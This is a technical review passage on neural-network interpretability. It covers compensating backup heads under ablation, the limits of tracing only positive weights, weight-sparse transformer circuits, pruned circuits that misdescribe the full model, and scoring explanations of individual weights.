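The components that compensate for an ablated one are often outside the traced pathway. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence about Mary and John in which John gives a drink to someone, the model has to continue with "Mary". Three attention heads are mainly responsible for writing the right name. Removing all three reduces the correct name's lead over the wrong one from 2.57 by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

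Gong and colleagues look for such backups by measuring each head's ablation effect with the main heads present and again with them removed, then ranking the heads by how much the effect grows. For 141 candidate heads, this takes 284 evaluations, two for each candidate and two shared by all. The method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score based on the intact model. When the researchers instead removed the wrong three heads, matched for damage and depth, the figure fell to 40%, so the method depends on which heads are removed.

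A completely dormant backup component can be provably indistinguishable from an irrelevant one if we know only its activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it from the intact model. The proof doesn't cover weights, so a weight trace could in principle reveal a connection to a backup before anything activates it, but the trace would have to include negative weights.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that these components usually don't switch on at all. On their account, they oppose the main signal all along, and removing the signal also removes their opposition. Suppose that p contributes its own value to the output and has an activation of 2. Compare a neuron that always subtracts half of p with a backup that contributes ReLU(1 − p):

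| Activation of p | Contribution of the opposing neuron | Contribution of the backup |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

In both cases, zeroing p removes a contribution of 2 but raises the other neuron's contribution by 1, so the output falls by only 1. Because the other neuron's contribution changes by the same amount whether it is an opposing neuron or a backup, testing p only at its normal value and at zero can't distinguish the two by that change. Halving p can, because the opposing neuron loses half its effect while the backup stays off. Positive-only tracing would drop both paths, because each includes one negative weight.

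Ahmad and colleagues asked four language models whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each model that accounted for just over half of the verdict. They then moved these neurons' activations in steps from their normal values towards those for the opposite answer, and measured how much each later component contributed. Of 81 components, 68 responded reliably, most of them by opposing the main neurons. Straight lines fitted to three settings predicted the settings in between fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation depending on the model.

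This is good evidence that much of the apparent compensation in these models is opposition already present in the intact model. It doesn't rule out true backups. The researchers chose the components for their connection to words about truth, and they note that another smooth curve might fit as well as a straight line does. On the task with Mary and John, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the pattern.

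They also found that weights help predict the size of the response, but not its direction. The more closely a main neuron's output vector matched a later component's input weights, the more that component's contribution tended to change, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. Someone tracing a circuit could use this match to shortlist components that might compensate, then ablate only those.

The opposition between neighbouring layers described earlier may also explain some of the compensation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found this opposition in five of seven families of language models. A layer's correction grew or shrank roughly in line with the previous layer's contribution, so ablating part of one layer probably weakens the next layer's opposition to it. But GPT-2 was one of the two families without this pattern, so it can't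 explain the backups that Gong and colleagues studied in GPT-2.

A network can't always compensate for a removed part. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) removed layers from models that make predictions from tables of data. Performance often dropped immediately and recovered in later layers, but in one model it usually didn't recover after the loss of an early layer.

### Comparing the methods

A good first test of a pathway traced from positive weights is to replace its neurons' activations with their values on a matched input where the behaviour is absent. Path patching can then test the few connections that seem to matter. The strongest inhibitors of the final neurons are also worth testing, even if the trace left them out, as is retesting any neuron that seems unimportant with its likely substitutes removed.

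| Method | What it needs | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive-only tracing | weights, but no runs | possible excitatory paths for any input | inhibition, disinhibition, thresholds, neurons that are never active |
| Tracing both signs | weights, but no runs | possible paths of either sign, including to dormant backups | thresholds, and which paths an input uses |
| Zero ablation | one forward pass per neuron and input | whether the network needs a neuron's output | inhibitors that are off, neurons with a backup |
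| Mean ablation | the same, plus a reference set | whether a neuron's variation matters | effects that happen to vanish at the average |
| Resample ablation | the same, plus a matched input | what carries the difference between two inputs | anything the two inputs share, neurons with a backup |
| Path patching | one forward pass per connection and input, plus a matched input | which connection carries an effect | connections that matter only in combination |
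| Gradient estimates | one forward and one backward pass per input, or about ten of each for integrated gradients | the approximate effect of every neuron | effects that depend on crossing a threshold, dormant backups |
| Ablation before and after removing a known group | two evaluations per candidate, plus two | backups for that group | backups for other groups |

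## Networks trained to have few connections

After Turner and colleagues removed 85% of the virtual weights in their one-layer model, about 50 million remained, far too many to trace by hand. Another approach is to force most weights to zero during training, so that the trained network has few connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models this way in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, which should make them among the easiest networks to trace.

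### Training and pruning

The models resemble GPT-2 and predict Python code. Most have eight layers and a 2,048-dimensional residual stream. After each training step, the researchers keep the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They start by keeping all the weights and gradually keep fewer over the first half of training. A weight's sign doesn't affect whether they keep it, so negative weights remain as readily as positive ones.

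In these networks, the coordinates of the residual stream, or channels, are not arbitrary as they are in an ordinary transformer, because rotating the stream would make most of the zero weights nonzero. The lists of receivers are also much shorter. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) puts each neuron's connections at a few dozen, compared with thousands in a dense network, where nearly all weights are nonzero.

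Gao and colleagues found each circuit by searching for the smallest set of nodes that could do a task, rather than by tracing. They wrote 20 tasks with two possible next tokens each, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

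The search gives every node an adjustable number. If the number is above zero, the node works normally. Otherwise, the search fixes the node at its mean activation over the training data, on every token of every prompt. The researchers then adjust all the numbers by gradient descent to minimise

task loss + λ × (number of nodes kept)

where λ sets how much each extra node costs. (An on/off switch has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the backward pass uses the slope of a smooth curve instead.) They usually kept just enough nodes for a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

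The circuit still does the task when every other node is fixed at its mean, and the model does the task badly when only the circuit's nodes are removed. The first result is weaker evidence, because the search selects nodes by exactly this measure. Removing the circuit's nodes was not part of the objective, so the second result is a more independent check.

### A circuit for closing strings

The simplest circuit that the researchers describe has 12 nodes and nine edges, and closes a string after an opening bracket and quotation mark. It works like this:

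1. The opening token writes to channel 207 if the mark is double and to channel 205 if it is single.
2. In the first MLP layer, neuron 863 reads channel 207 and neuron 2790 reads channel 205.
3. Both neurons write to channel 985, which detects either kind of mark, and to channel 460, which is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
4. At the end of the string, a later attention head uses channel 985 to find the opening mark and copies its type from channel 460 to channel 83. The model then predicts the matching mark.

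The circuit diagram by Gao and colleagues gives all nine weights:

| Part of the circuit | Connections | Negative weights | Positive weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First MLP layer: two into the neurons and four out of them | 6 | −0.1, −0.15, −0.15, −0.2, −0.23 | +0.18 |
| Attention head: one to find the mark, two to copy its type | 3 | −2.5 | +1.56, +4.0 |

Tracing only positive weights would fail in the first layer. Every path through that layer uses two of the six weights, one into a neuron and one out of it, but only one of the six is positive. A trace that started after this layer would also fail, because the weight of −2.5 breaks either the link that finds the opening mark or the link that copies its type.

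Negative weights are not necessarily inhibitory here, because residual channels, like gated neurons, can have negative values. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announce a visualiser for the Python model in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, and note that the model's positive and negative activations both carry meaning. One neuron activates most positively on the keyword "for" and most negatively on the function "sorted".

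Tracing weights of both signs is much more promising. The two neurons and the attention head's two channels have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, including the nine in the circuit. Someone could inspect all 41 by hand, and Gao and colleagues are optimistic that one could understand this circuit without any data from the task.

They are less optimistic about the other two circuits they worked out in detail. One tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string, and its components have 100 edges. The other counts nested brackets. Its six main channels have 283 edges, and the components that the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. All three circuits were chosen because they seemed simple, and the networks were built to be readable, but only the simplest circuit looked easy to trace from weights alone.

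### Testing a circuit by its mistakes

The bracket circuit is better evidence than its size suggests, because it predicts errors that nobody had looked for. The model has to close a flat list with one bracket and a nested list with two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head uses a high average to detect nesting.

An average is a poor way to count open brackets because it also depends on the number of tokens. Suppose the signal is 1 at each open bracket and 0 elsewhere. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. If this description of the circuit is right, the model should mistake long nested lists for flat ones. It should also mistake a flat list for a nested one if an earlier comment contains an unmatched bracket.

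Gao and colleagues found both errors. The failure on long lists occurred in the unpruned model, and dense models of similar ability failed in the same way. These results are strong evidence that the explanation captures something the full model does, since the pruning task included neither kind of input.

### What sparsity costs

At the same task loss, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well overall. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of equal ability.

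Part of this inefficiency comes from hardware. Graphics chips are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers, not blocks with zeros scattered through them. On an Nvidia H100, the units specialised for dense multiplication do about 16 times as much arithmetic per second as the rest of the chip. Gao and colleagues consider some inefficiency unavoidable and think models with few connections are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

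For a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes circuits smaller and predictions better, because each neuron then has fewer connections and there are more possible places for those connections. So far, the researchers have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

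*The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* says the main benefit of sparse weights is certainty that there are no interference weights. That certainty depends on treating each neuron and channel as a single feature. In the more complex circuits, Gao and colleagues still found concepts spread over several nodes that also had other functions, although less than in dense models. A nonzero weight can therefore still combine several connections between features, as in any network with polysemantic neurons.

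### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

A pruned circuit can do a task in a way that the full model doesn't. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main experiment on two-layer models trained on simple English stories and mostly reproduced the basic result. On two of three tasks, all the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third, two of them did, by a smaller margin. The circuits looked readable, and Drori then compared them with the models they came from.

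Drori tested the pruning method by using it to look for a circuit that performs a nonsense task. After a prompt such as "when rita went to the woods," the circuit had to continue with "when", and after the same prompt with a man's name it had to continue with "is". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, continuing with "she" or "he", needed about 10 nodes. The nonsense task needed the larger circuit, which is somewhat reassuring, but 30 nodes is still few.

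Pruning can remove nodes that cancel others, creating behaviour that the full model doesn't show. Suppose that, given a woman's name, one node adds 2 to the logit for "when" and another subtracts 2, so together they have no effect. If pruning keeps the first and removes the second, the circuit raises that logit by 2, although the node and weight it uses both exist in the full model.

Drori also found differences in circuits for sensible tasks. In the full model, an attention head attended mainly to the person's name before the model predicted "he" or "she". The pruned circuit had no nodes for setting the head's attention pattern, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because its remaining nodes responded almost only to names. In another circuit, a node that was positive on men's names in the full model became negative on women's names after pruning, so a label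 based on the pruned circuit would have been wrong.

The clearest practical failure came from prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the right continuation is "him". Drori pruned only on prompts in which the two people had opposite genders. Two rules then give the right answer:

| Prompt | Gender of the first person | Opposite of the second person's gender |
|---|---|---|
| Leo, then Mia | him | him |
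| Leo, then Alex (a man here) | him | her |

The full model was right on 89% of opposite-gender prompts and 81% of same-gender ones, so it must mostly have used the first rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the circuits used only the second rule and failed on same-gender prompts. A low task loss was therefore not enough to tell which rule the model followed, and a different random start could lead to a different explanation.

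These results depend partly on how Drori pruned. Gao and colleagues replaced the values of removed nodes with their means, while Drori set them to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits. Drori later thought that using means might have given more faithful circuits, though the one for the pronoun task would have had about 100 nodes. One commenter on the post was surprised that zeros gave smaller circuits, having generally found the opposite. We can't conclude that the string or bracket circuits have the same faults, since Drori's models, tasks and ablation method all differ from the original ones.

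Normalisation also helped the circuits to cheat. In the full model, many nodes may together write 3 in the direction of the right answer, in a stream of length 10, which normalises to 0.3. A pruned circuit may write only 0.5, but if its stream has a length of 1, that normalises to 0.5. When Drori kept the divisor at its value in the full model, circuits with the same loss became much larger. This made one model's circuits generalise better to same-gender prompts, but it made another's generalise worse, so it isn't a complete fix. (Each set of 100 runs also shared the same pruning settings, which may have happened to suit one model better than the other.)

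In a reply to Drori, a commenter who works on a different way of splitting networks into parts reported similar problems and suggested a harder test. The researcher chooses which nodes to keep, and an optimiser then selects which of the others to remove to maximise the loss. In the example with +2 and −2, the optimiser would leave the opposing node in place and the nonsense circuit would fail. The optimiser must remove the same nodes for every prompt in a batch, because otherwise it could exploit noise to break even a good circuit.

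Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, but that the results reveal little about whether sparse training is worthwhile. That seems right, because the weights in Drori's examples were accurate and few enough to read, and the errors came from assuming that nodes behave the same way after the rest of the network is removed. Someone who found the same pathway by tracing would also have to make that assumption, or test it by intervening in the full model.

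### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid this problem by removing a single weight and leaving everything else intact. They also don't start from a task. For each weight they sample from the MLP layers, they ask when it matters across ordinary text:

1. Set the weight to zero and measure how much the model's prediction changes at every token.
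2. Take the tokens that account for 90% of the total change, with up to eight tokens of context on each side.
3. Ask a language model for a short Python function that picks out such tokens, and repeat to get 100 candidates.
4. Test each function by switching the weight on only where the function says it matters, and then only where it says it doesn't.

The two runs in the last step give two scores, called recovery and inverse:

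recovery = 1 − (L_on − L_full) / (L_zero − L_full)

inverse = 1 − (L_off − L_full) / (L_zero − L_full)

L_full is the loss of the intact model and L_zero is the loss without the weight. L_on is the loss with the weight present only where the function predicts that it matters, and L_off is the loss with the weight present everywhere else. A good explanation has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0.

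Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3410. Restoring the weight only where the function applies brings the loss to 2.3401, so recovery is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Restoring it everywhere else instead brings the loss to 2.3408, so inverse is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. A weight passes if recovery is at least 0.75, inverse is at most 0.25, and the function applies to no more than half of all tokens. This weight meets the first two conditions. One weight in the Python model passed with a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%, and its function checks whether the token is "import" or "from".

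Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested nonzero weights in four models. They scored each explanation on the text it came from, then on new text, and finally on ten further samples. In the last test, a weight passed only if its average score reliably cleared the bar:

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten further samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
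| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives 12 to 31% for the sparse models, which matches none of these columns. Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training set. Among the sparse models' weights whose removal changed the loss most, about a quarter passed the strictest test.

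The gap between sparse and dense models is more certain than the pass rates themselves. Using a different language model to write the explanations changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but the order of the four models stayed the same. Part of the gap may come from the way it was measured, because few weights in the dense models had a large effect on their own, and a tiny effect is hard to explain reliably even if the weight has a clear role.

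Most nonzero weights failed the test even in the sparse models. Some may have meanings that a short Python function can't express. One weight in the string-closing circuit matters inside an open string. Its best explanation scored −0.98 when the function could use only the current token, and 0.83 when it could also use up to eight earlier tokens. The input weights connecting channels 207 and 205 to the two quotation-mark neurons scored 0.99 and 0.98, so the two studies agree well on this part of the circuit.

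One neuron in Drori's sparse model shows what tracing only positive weights would miss. The neuron activates on verbs of speech and has 86 nonzero input weights. Among the 20 strongest, six positive weights come from inputs that respond to words such as "said", "whispered" and "shouted". Three negative weights come from inputs that respond to words such as "thought" and "believed". These lower the neuron's activation, which helps it tell speaking from thinking.

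Even an explanation that passes describes only when a weight matters, not what the weight contributes to the computation. Explaining each weight in a chain is therefore not enough to explain the circuit.

### Back to dense models

All of these circuits come from models trained to be readable. Gao and colleagues made a preliminary attempt to connect such circuits to an ordinary model by training a sparse model alongside a dense one. At each layer, a learned "bridge" converts activations between the two models. The training is designed to make combinations of sparse and dense layers predict the same next tokens as the dense model.

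They then found the channel in the sparse model that separates double from single quotation marks. On a prompt with a double mark, they changed this channel to its value for a single mark and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

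These interventions suggest that the two models represent quotation marks in related ways. They don't show that the dense model's neurons are connected like the sparse model's, because any trace still follows the sparse model's weights. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan et al., 2026) instead replaces a model's attention and MLP matrices with sparse factors, and one version of the method requires no data. When the whole model is replaced this way, the nonzero values need further training, so a trace would again follow the weights of a modified model.
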